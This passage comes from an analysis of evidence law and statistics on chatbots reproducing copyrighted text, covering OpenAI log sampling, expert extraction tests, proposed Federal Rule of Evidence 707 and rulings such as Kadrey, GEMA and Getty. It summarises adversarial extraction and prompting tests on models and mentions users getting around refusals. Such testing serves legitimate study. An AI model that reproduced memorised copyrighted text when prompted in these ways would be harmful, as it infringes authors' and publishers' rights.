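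The news figures show a similar pattern. According to PPC Land's account of OpenAI's brief, the parties' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in the 108 million conversations. If those 68 include OpenAI's 24, the rate was 0.5 per million in the earlier conversations and 1.2 per million in the later sample.

The filter may still have an effect. The experts may have defined a match differently, and OpenAI did not assemble the earlier sets as a random sample for the court. Web browsing may also explain the result. The publishers say that none of the earlier conversations include answers for which ChatGPT fetched web pages, while some of the 20 million do. Some of the 24 instances may therefore be copies of fetched pages, not memorized text.

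#### Deleted and replaced conversations

The sample also lacks conversations that no longer existed when OpenAI retrieved the data. The publishers say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations they had selected because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, though those two figures come to about 9%. They also say the replacements left the sample with too few conversations that included web browsing.

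Even if the missing 10% had been ten times as likely as the rest to contain copied articles, a complete sample would have had only about 46 instances instead of 24, or roughly one in 440,000 conversations.

Conversations that users deleted themselves, or held in a temporary mode that doesn't save them, are a bigger gap. In June 2025, Stein accepted that some users might delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. He called this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). If users deleted a share d of all conversations, and those were k times as likely to contain copied text, the overall rate would be the rate in the sample multiplied by:

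(1 − d) + dk

If users deleted a third of their conversations, and the deleted ones were ten times as likely as the rest to contain copied text, the overall rate would be four times as high, or about one in 208,000. For the rate to reach one in 1,000, the deleted conversations would have to be about 2,500 times as likely to contain copied text. That seems implausible, because people also delete chats about their health, jobs and relationships. Deletion could make OpenAI's rate several times too low, but it probably doesn't hide a large amount of copying.

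### The experts' own prompts

Experts for both sides also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert found no regurgitation in 68,000 outputs on 710 random articles, which puts an upper limit on the regurgitation rate.

Statisticians have a shortcut for such results, called the rule of three. If N independent tries produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N, because a higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Here it gives:

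3 / 68,000 ≈ 0.0044%

That is about one in 23,000, or 37 times the rate in the conversation logs, so the test can't confirm that copying is as rare as it is in the logs. If the two rates were equal, 68,000 outputs would contain only 0.08 instances on average, and a test of this size would find none about 92% of the time.

None of the prompts produced a copy, even though all of them concerned the publishers' work and 2% to 12% of relevant conversations may have produced one. Perhaps real users asked for text more directly or asked about much more famous articles. OpenAI's expert judged that in 63 of the 68 alleged regurgitations the user would have known where the text came from, which fits either explanation. Alternatively, the estimate of the number of relevant conversations may have been far too low.

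The 68,000 outputs are not independent, though, because there were about 96 for each article. Applying the rule of three to the 710 articles instead gives an upper limit of 0.42% on the share of the publishers' works that ChatGPT would copy in response to such prompts. The publishers together assert about 10.8 million works, so the limit is about 46,000 of them.

For the adversarial test, the same expert chose one article from each of 19 news outlets. The test recovered 2.3% of an article on average, which could mean a sentence or so from every article, or 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18. Only one of the 19 articles came from the Times, which has more than six million articles in the case, so the test is weak evidence about its archive.

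#### The publishers' tests

The 250 million prompts came from experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis. The effort was less extreme than OpenAI presents it, because the three groups assert copyright in so many works. The prompts would come to about 41 per article if they were spread evenly over the Times's articles alone.

OpenAI says the models copied parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, but that could still be more than 150,000 articles. The percentage also depends on how many articles the experts tried. If they tried only half, the models copied from about 5% of the articles tried.

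OpenAI compares the average share recovered from each affected article, under 4.4%, with the 16% of the text that the plaintiffs' experts obtained in the Google Books litigation, which Google still won. This average, too, could hide large differences between articles. If 4% of the affected articles came out whole and the rest yielded 0.4% each, the average would still be about 4.4%. The complete copies would matter a great deal to a publisher, and might also matter to a judge deciding whether ChatGPT can replace the originals.

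#### The authors' test

The authors' expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts, almost all of which gave the model a passage from one of the authors' books and told it to continue word for word. OpenAI calls this brute force. The case involves 212 books, so that is about 25,000 prompts per book, or one for every four words of a 100,000-word novel. Going through each book once, with a new starting point every few words, would take about as many, so the number alone doesn't show that the expert kept repeating prompts until one worked.

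The longest unbroken passage was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, or about six printed pages. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the book. The passage is more than 15 times as long as the longest one from any book in the conversation logs. The result is very strong evidence that the model memorized this part of the novel, but much weaker evidence that readers get such passages from ChatGPT.

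The 0.62% covers only the longest single passage, so it doesn't measure how much of the novel the model memorized. Adding up all the long matching blocks, as Ahmed and colleagues did for Harry Potter, could give a much higher figure.

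## Rules for admitting outputs that vary from run to run

In a US federal court, a jury sees a model's output only if the judge admits it under the Federal Rules of Evidence. These rules took effect in 1975, and their drafters had human witnesses and paper records in mind, not programs that answer the same question differently each time.

Suppose a reporter at the *Harbour Gazette* gives a chatbot the first sentence of the ferry article and asks it to continue. It prints the next 80 words exactly, then adds that it learned them from the *Gazette*'s archive. She takes a screenshot. The newspaper's lawyer could use it to prove any of these claims:

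| Claim | In the *Gazette*'s case | What the lawyer has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The model produced the output | The chatbot printed these 80 words | That the screenshot shows what appeared |
| The output is true | The developer trained the model on the archive | That the chatbot gives reliable answers about its training |
| The output is typical | Readers who ask for the article get it | How often the chatbot gives this answer |

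Randomness doesn't affect a claim that the chatbot printed a passage, even if it did so only once in 10,000 tries. A claim based on the chatbot's account of its own training is much weaker, because the chatbot can invent that account and give a different one the next time. For a claim about how often the chatbot produces an output, the lawyer needs a rate, which can't be calculated from one screenshot.

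### Relevance

Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The screenshot easily meets this test as evidence of memorization, because an exact match of 80 words is too long to be a coincidence.

The screenshot's relevance to what readers receive depends on how many times the reporter tried to get the passage. Suppose one chatbot prints it half the time and another prints it once in 10,000 tries. If she tried once, she would be 5,000 times as likely to succeed with the first chatbot. If she tried 50,000 times, she would almost certainly succeed with either, so the screenshot would be almost no evidence of which one she used.

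### Authentication

Under Rule 901, the lawyer must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the screenshot is what the newspaper says it is. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, describes this as a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The reporter can usually meet it by testifying that she typed the prompt and that the screenshot shows the answer.

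Rule 901(b)(9) also lets a lawyer authenticate evidence by describing a process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Whether output from a chatbot that changes its answers can pass this test depends on which process the lawyer has to describe. To prove that the chatbot printed the 80 words, the lawyer describes how the computer captured the screen, and the result is accurate if the image matches what appeared. If the lawyer wants to prove that the developer used the archive, they would have to describe the chatbot itself and show that it answers such questions correctly.

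The news publishers' experts sent 250 million prompts, and nobody watched them all. In a test of that size, a script logs each prompt and answer. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person authenticate such a log with a written certification instead of testifying in court. The certification doesn't establish that the log's contents are reliable, so the other side can still object on that ground.

Screenshots are also easy to fake, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. The committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. A party that alleges a fake would first need enough evidence for a jury to find that the item was faked, and the other side would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers only fakes made with generative AI, so it would not apply to a screenshot that someone edited by hand. It would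 not apply to a genuine chatbot answer either, because the lawyer presents the answer as AI output.

Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. In a suit against an AI company, the defendant may have its own log of the conversation and can check whether it took place. OpenAI complained that the Times had rearranged quotes from its conversations with ChatGPT, not that it had invented them.

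### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The rules call that person the declarant and define a statement as a person's assertion, so a chatbot can't be a declarant.

This makes no difference for the 80 words. The *Gazette* isn't using them to prove that two ferries collided, so they would not be hearsay even if a human had written them on request.

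The chatbot's remark about the archive is different because the newspaper wants the jury to believe it. If a former employee of the developer had told the reporter the same thing, the hearsay rule might well keep it out. The rule doesn't cover a chatbot's remark, even though nobody can cross-examine a chatbot either.

No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin calls this a gap in an article whose abstract is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and let courts use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. Under his proposal, the *Gazette* could still show the jury the 80 words but would need an exception for the remark about the archive.

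The newspaper might argue that the rules let it use the remark against the developer as the developer's own statement. That argument is weak because nobody at the company wrote or approved the remark, and winning it would not make the remark any more reliable.

The reporter's notes can be hearsay too. If she captioned the screenshot "first attempt", the lawyer could not normally use the caption to prove that she got the output on her first try. She would have to testify, and the developer's lawyer could then ask her how many times she had tried.

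### Unfair prejudice

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. A judge may well exclude a screenshot of one success chosen from 20,000 tries if the newspaper offers it to show what readers get. The judge would more likely admit the same screenshot to show memorization, where it has real value, and instruct the jury not to treat it as evidence of what readers get.

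A live demonstration in court would be riskier. If a chatbot reproduces a passage in 24% of tries, there is a 44% chance that three tries in front of the jury would all fail. Jurors could easily conclude that the model had not memorized the passage, even though a user who kept asking would soon get it.

The rule also limits what evidence the developer can present. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case. A developer that wanted to show jurors how to fake a chatbot screenshot would probably need some reason to think the reporter had faked one.

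### Expert reliability

The reporter can describe what she saw. To say that the model's weights contain the article, or that 3% of readers would receive it, the newspaper will normally need an expert, and Rule 702 then applies. The newspaper must show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
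4. The expert applied them reliably to the case.

Judges also use factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They ask whether anyone has tested or peer-reviewed the method, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case over a family trust, an expert used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculation of damages but could not remember his prompts or explain how Copilot worked. According to an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reprinted for its May meeting, the court tried Copilot itself and got a different value each time it entered the same prompt. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and did not trust the expert's figures.

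*Weber* is a state case, but federal judges would probably find its reasoning persuasive. That reasoning doesn't imply that they should exclude tests of a chatbot because its answers vary. The *Weber* expert used Copilot to do a calculation, and varying answers made it unreliable for that purpose. If the lawsuit had been about whether Copilot gives customers inconsistent financial advice, the court's experiment, in which Copilot gave different answers to the same question, would have been good evidence.

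When courts require experts to explain their tools, a similar distinction applies between the tool and the thing being tested. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a patent expert's testimony partly because he could not explain how a program had calculated its scores. An expert who measures how often a chatbot reproduces articles doesn't have to explain why the model chose each word, any more than someone who crash-tests a car has to explain the chemistry of its steel. But if the expert uses a second model to judge whether the outputs are copies, that model is a measuring tool, and its reliability becomes an issue.

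### The history of proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts who rely on AI. It isn't clear whether the rule applies when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert, for example through an employee who ran facial recognition software but doesn't know how it works. The committee drafted Rule 707 to cover such cases.

In May 2025, the committee recommended publishing the draft (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025), and the judiciary released it for public comment that August. The draft required a party offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a human. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

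By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the term could cover GPS data and surveillance footage, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*.

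Critics also feared that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony, because the committee might seem to invite AI evidence without an expert by setting conditions for it. The law professor Andrea Roth, who had advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her argument is stronger, because a party that can already offer such evidence without proving its reliability gains nothing from a rule that requires proof.

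The objection that the rule was premature is harder to answer. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the draft addressed a speculative future need. Public defenders told the committee in May that they were already seeing such evidence in criminal cases. They were especially worried about tools that copy a phone's contents and also infer its owner's key contacts.

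The committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general. The new version drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate.

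On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance this version and reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, for a meeting in early June. It planned to consult technical experts and trial lawyers at a mini-conference in the autumn, on October 15 according to LexVisio. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, asked the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

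Published coverage does not make clear whether the mini-conference led to a decision. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Furman told members in May that a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, a rule published a year later could not take effect before December 2029, which is probably too late for most of the copyright suits now in court.

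Even if adopted, Rule 707 would apply to few extraction demonstrations. It would cover only output that would be expert testimony if a human gave it, which an 80-word passage about a ferry would not be. It would also apply only when no expert testifies, but experts present the large extraction studies in court, so Rule 702 already covers those.

Rule 707 would cover an AI system's assessment of copying. One of the committee's examples is a program that compares two works of art and scores how similar they are. If Disney offered such a program's score for a Midjourney picture of Darth Vader without calling an expert, the rule would apply to the score but not to the picture.

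### Applying Rule 702 to a prompting study

#### Repeatable rates

A prompting study can be repeatable even when individual answers vary. Suppose a passage appears in 1% of tries and two laboratories each send the prompt 10,000 times. Each should get about 100 copies, and 95% of the time a laboratory will get between 80 and 120. If one gets 104 and the other 93, their results agree. If the second gets 30, chance does not plausibly explain the difference, and the laboratories probably tested different things.

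Finding out what differed between two runs requires good records. A developer can change the model behind a chatbot without changing the name users see, so the expert should record the exact version and the date, along with the settings, the system prompt, any web access and whether the test used the API or the public website. An expert who saved only the successful outputs and the name "GPT-4" would have trouble showing that the method was reliable, and the other side could not repeat the test.

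The committee's explanatory note to the revised Rule 707 contains a useful checklist for such studies, although the rule itself would rarely apply to them. Judges would ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether someone had validated the process in circumstances similar to the case. An expert who tested a bare model through an API could easily fail to show that similarity if the newspaper's claim is about readers who use the website.

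#### The error rate

*Daubert*'s error-rate factor applies to the expert's method, not the chatbot. A memorization study can report false matches or miss memorized text. The size of the negative control limits what the expert can claim about false matches.

Suppose the expert runs the test on 300 articles published after the model's training ended and finds no false matches. By the rule of three, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 1%. If the study reports copying in 3% of the newspaper's articles, up to a third of those results could be false. With 3,000 control articles and no false matches, the limit falls to 0.1%, so up to one in 30 of the reported results could be false.

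When a test misses memorized text, the error mostly hurts the newspaper's own case. The error becomes important when the developer's expert finds nothing and concludes that the model memorized nothing. That expert should show that the test works, perhaps by running it on a text the model is known to have memorized.

#### The number of runs

Rule 702 sets no minimum number of runs. One long exact match may be enough for a claim about memorization, but a claim about frequency also requires a count of the failed attempts. The other side may want the prompts behind that count. Its right to them is still in dispute because the district court in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* has put on hold an order to disclose an expert's AI prompts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026).

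### Models that change or disappear

In its commentary on the *Shell* order, the law firm Spencer Fane connects Rule 702 with how developers update and retire their models. A lawsuit can take years, so the version the plaintiff tested may no longer be publicly available when an expert testifies.

In its note on Rule 707, the committee asks whether the opposing side has access to the system. The committee seems to have in mind cases such as a prosecution in which the government relies on a company's software and the defendant can't examine it. In a suit against an AI company, however, the side that wants to challenge the test owns the model and may be the only one that can still run it.

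If judges excluded every test that can no longer be repeated, developers would have a reason to delete old models. It would be fairer to ask why the model is unavailable. If a developer kept the weights, it could offer both sides supervised access. If it deleted them after a lawsuit became likely, it would have a weak argument for excluding the plaintiff's results, and it might face penalties for failing to preserve evidence.

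Some facts can still be proved without the model. The developer's server logs may show which prompt the plaintiff's tester sent, when they sent it, and what answer they received. If the tester also saved every attempt, the logs can confirm the success rate. But neither side can try new prompts or settings, so the developer can't test its theory that a slightly different prompt would not have produced that answer.

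A test of a newer model is a poor substitute for a test of the older one, as Freeman and colleagues may have found when they tried to reproduce Exhibit J. If the new version fails to reproduce the articles, that doesn't show that the old one never copied them. But a test of the newer model may well be the better evidence if the plaintiff wants a court order about what the company does next.

### Few rulings so far

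No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to admit or exclude an expert's prompting test of a model. The closest decisions concern experts who used AI for other purposes. In a suit over an axe, a federal court in New York refused to exclude an engineer who, after finishing his report, had asked ChatGPT how to attach a hammer head to its handle, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reported that a federal court in Washington state excluded an expert report because it contained citations that AI tools had invented.

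The summary judgment motions in the OpenAI copyright cases rely heavily on prompting tests. The motions were still undecided on November 11, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

A copyright suit in California over models made by the company Mosaic may produce a more direct ruling. The defendants want the judge to reject a witness who, they say, asked ChatGPT whether an AI model had memorized certain works and repeated its answers. They argue that this does not make him an expert, according to Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026). In what is probably the same case, authors replied in August that their expert's use of a language model for testing is no reason to exclude his opinion, Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports. They call the method "LLM-as-judge", meaning that one large language model evaluates another's output.

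The defendants are right if the expert only asked ChatGPT for its opinion. ChatGPT has no special knowledge of what another company's model contains, so its answer has the same weakness as the chatbot's remark about the *Gazette*'s archive. The authors have a better argument if the expert had ChatGPT compare pairs of texts and checked a sample of its answers by hand.

Even a fairly accurate judging model can mislead when copying is rare. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and the expert gives it 1,000 pairs of texts, of which 20 are copies. It would flag about 19 of the copies, but also about 49 of the other 980 pairs, so more than 70% of the flagged pairs would not be copies. The expert could fix this by reading all 68 flagged pairs, which would take an afternoon. The jury could then check the remaining matches for itself.

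## How judges have weighed prompted outputs

A judge who admits a prompted output still has to decide how much it proves. Between May and November 2025, courts in the United States, Germany and England decided five cases that are relevant to that question. The effort behind the prompts mattered a great deal in some and hardly at all in others, depending mainly on what the plaintiff had to prove.

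### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Meta's expert, using adversarial prompts, could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the authors' books. Using the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, the authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

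Chhabria described tokens as words and punctuation marks, and elsewhere in the opinion he referred to 50 words rather than 50 tokens. But 50 tokens are about 37 words, or 0.04% of a 100,000-word novel.

The standard extraction test stops at 50 tokens. If the experts used that test, no result could have exceeded 50 tokens, and success in 60% of tests would be strong evidence that the model had memorized the passages they tried. The expert's testimony about percentages therefore supports the ruling better than the 50-token figure does.

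Chhabria relied on these results at three points in his fair use analysis. When the authors argued that Llama merely repackaged their books, he answered that it would not output enough of their text to do so. He also doubted that the amount Meta had copied mattered, since so little of it could reach the public. On market harm, he found that Llama could not replace the books. He compared Llama with Google Books, but the comparison is loose, because the 16% of a book that Google's users could see was a total across many snippets, while the 50-token figure for Llama is the length of a single passage.

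The effort behind the tests helped Meta, because if experts work hard and get only 37 words, ordinary users will probably get even less. When a tester's hard work produces a long passage, the company can object that no customer would do the same.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Chhabria accepted that Llama could produce short passages but thought they were too short to matter. The US Copyright Office's summary of the case goes too far in saying he noted that Llama did not regurgitate any works.

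Chhabria thought the authors had neglected a better argument, which he called market dilution. A model that never copies a sentence could still help people flood the market with competing novels. Extraction prompts could not prove this. The authors would have needed evidence of what ordinary users write with Llama and whether that writing takes sales from their books. They would also have needed to compare Llama with a model trained without copyrighted books, which he considered the right baseline. They offered no such evidence, so Meta won. But he limited the ruling to these 13 authors and wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Rijo reports that several of the outside briefs in the OpenAI copyright cases argue against the dilution theory.

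The ruling left open a claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books while downloading them. Parties normally can't appeal a partial ruling like this one until the rest of the case is over.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Two days before Chhabria ruled, Judge William Alsup of the same court decided a similar case, in which three authors had sued Anthropic over the training of Claude. They did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books.

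In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the books almost word for word and could have recited them. He still ruled that the training was fair use. Anthropic used software to filter the public's prompts and the models' answers, and nothing in the record showed that a copy had reached the public. Alsup compared this software to Google's limits on how much of a book its users could see.

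A copy inside the model therefore did not defeat fair use by itself. Alsup added that the authors "would have a different case" if users had received infringing outputs, and that they could bring that case if users ever did.

Alsup's account of the filters covers only the evidence in that case, not everything Claude could do. The music publishers in *Concord* had alleged since 2023 that Claude gave out song lyrics on request. Within three months of the ruling, Ahmed and colleagues had extracted Harry Potter text from Claude. Alsup did not have to decide whether a copy that reaches one researcher after 258 attempts counts as a copy that reaches users, but a plaintiff who relied on the Harry Potter result would raise that question.

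Alsup also ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated books in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those books, so an appeals court will probably never review his ruling on training.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them verbatim when asked simple questions. On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich largely agreed and upheld GEMA's claims for damages, information and an order against further copying, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

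CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the judges treated prompting as a way to find out whether a model contains a work, and stressed that very simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics. Inferring that a model contains song lyrics because the chatbot outputs them is sound, as it was in *Concord*, unless the chatbot looked them up on the web.

*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found two kinds of copy, one in the model itself and one in the answer the user received. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of text. The judges held that this exception covered preparing the training data but not the training itself.

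Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that OpenAI attributed any text its chatbot generated to user prompts beyond its control. The judges rejected this argument. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, they held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and had designed and operated the models, and because the models, not the simple prompts, determined what the answers contained.

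OpenAI's argument would be stronger if a user had pasted in half a song and asked for the rest, or had spent hours getting around a refusal. Even then, it would help only with the copy in the answer, because the copy in the model would exist before anyone typed a prompt.

ChatGPT had altered some of the lyrics, but the judges found the original elements still recognizable and did not require an exact copy. They dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

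*Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, objects to describing memorization as storage. The objection matters for whether the model legally counts as a copy, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics.

Alsup and the Munich judges reached opposite results from nearly the same premise. Alsup assumed that the model in his case contained copies and excused them as fair use. The Munich judges found that OpenAI's models contained copies, but they could not apply a general fair use defence because German law lists specific exceptions instead. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* identifies the models as versions 4 and 4o and lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the decision may not last.

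### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich decision, a London judge examined a plaintiff's prompts much more closely. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. In the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explained that Getty had dropped its main copyright claims by the end of the trial, partly because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the United Kingdom. Stability had also blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples of copied pictures, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on its claim about those pictures.

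One of Getty's remaining claims was for trademark infringement. Stable Diffusion sometimes added a version of the watermark from Getty or its iStock website to the pictures it generated. The parties agreed that Getty had to show at least one example of each watermark in the UK for each version of the model. They also agreed that Getty's own experiments counted only if the prompts resembled those of real users.

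Emma Varty, a solicitor for Getty, ran the experiments with Professor Hany Farid, Getty's technical expert. She testified that she wanted only to produce watermarks and would have used a prompt even if the pictures were ugly or ridiculous. Stability called the prompts contrived. Its expert, Professor Brox, described the experiments as an "adversarial attack" but said he did not mean this as criticism. He accepted them as "a proof of existence", and the experts agreed that the experiments did not show how often users would see a watermark.

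Smith therefore asked, for each kind of prompt, whether a real user would type it:

| Kind of prompt | Evidence that real users wrote such prompts | Did Smith accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Captions copied from Getty's website | None for Stable Diffusion | No |
| Getty captions reworded by ChatGPT | None | No |
| New captions in Getty's style | None | No |
| Short prompts containing "news photo" | One picture of Donald Trump in jail | Yes |
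| Short prompts containing "vector art" | Pictures posted online by two users | Yes |

#### Whether users copy captions

Getty argued that someone might paste in a caption to get a similar picture without paying for a licence. Getty had searched 470,000 prompts that customers had typed into its own image generator and found 690, or about 15 in every 10,000, that matched at least five words of a Getty caption. In a random sample of 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion users, only one matched, and it was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone could have written.

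Getty objected that the sample was too small, although its lawyers had agreed to it. For a comparison with Getty's own customers, it was large enough. If Stable Diffusion users had copied captions at the same rate, the chance of finding no more than one match would have been:

16 × e⁻¹⁵ ≈ 0.0005%

The sample of 10,000 prompts doesn't rule out that users occasionally copied captions from Getty's website. Even if none of the sampled prompts came from there, the true rate could be as high as three in 10,000, and Getty needed only one such user. The sample is also weaker evidence about the model's older versions, which first came out in 2022, because it came from people using two later versions in spring 2025. But Getty had to prove its case, and it could not name any Stable Diffusion user who had pasted in a caption.

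The reworded captions failed for the same reason, since a user would first have to find a caption and then change it. The captions written from scratch followed Getty's house style. One described an invented footballer, "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur", celebrating a win on a particular date at a named stadium. Mrs Justice Smith thought that only someone who knew Getty's captions would write this way.

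#### Whether users ask for a "news photo"

Varty had also tried the prompts "news photo" and "vector art" because she thought they might produce watermarks. Smith accepted them despite Varty's purpose, since she was concerned with whether ordinary users would write them.

The evidence for "news photo" was weak. An unknown person in an unknown location had made the Trump picture with version 1.5, which was not part of the case. But Farid had testified that users of another image generator often add stock phrases to make pictures look realistic. Smith inferred that UK users would have used "news photo" in the same way, and that at least one user of each of versions 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.1 had received a Getty watermark as a result. She made a similar finding about "vector art" and iStock watermarks for versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4.

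Ordinary users had also complained online, including one who reported Getty-like stamps on half the pictures from a prompt for a Japanese temple garden. Before the first release, one of Stability's prompt engineers had written that watermarks appeared in about one of every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. This evidence was better than Varty's in one respect, because neither person was trying to build a case against Stability.

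#### Failed attempts on later versions

Getty's evidence was much weaker for the two later versions, XL and 1.6. It made 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce watermarks and got none. Other experiments yielded four watermarked pictures, but most came from prompts that copied or reworded captions, a method Smith had already rejected. Internal messages showed that Stability had been removing watermarked pictures from the training data before it released XL. Smith concluded that watermarks were not a problem for ordinary users of these versions.

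Stability ran its own test on 1,000 prompts taken at random from a database of real ones. It generated 4,000 pictures with each of four versions and found no watermarks. Smith reasonably gave this very little weight, since by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of such prompts could still produce a watermark. Brox added that the database might contain too many artists' prompts, so the test probably underestimated the problem. Getty's captions probably overestimated it, and Smith did not try to estimate a rate in between.

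Mishcon de Reya reports that Getty won only on infringement that Smith called "historic" and "limited". Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* adds that Getty succeeded only on older versions of the model.

She also rejected Getty's claim that the model itself infringed its copyright. This does not directly contradict the Munich decision, because Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion contained copies of its photographs. Getty took the copyright ruling to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

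### Walters v. OpenAI

In defamation cases, a court has to consider what the reader of a false statement understood. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT to summarize a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters, who had nothing to do with that lawsuit, sued OpenAI.

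In a brief asking a Georgia court to dismiss the case, OpenAI (2023) argued that Riehl had "misused the software tool intentionally" and broken its terms of use. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described ChatGPT's answer as obviously wrong and said that Riehl had immediately confirmed the mistake.

On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI. She found that a reasonable reader "in [the journalist]'s position" could not have taken the output as fact (Covington, *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI*, 2025). She wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist, Riehl, that it could be inaccurate (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the accusation (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025).

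OpenAI's warnings reach every user, so they could help the company in almost any defamation suit. Riehl's disbelief applies only to him, a reader who knew enough to check. If an employer had read the same answer about a job applicant, believed it and rejected the applicant, OpenAI could still have cited the warnings but not the reader's disbelief. The decision therefore does not establish that a chatbot's statements can never defame anyone.

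Cason's second reason was that Walters could not prove actual malice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). As a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A private person would not always have to meet that standard.

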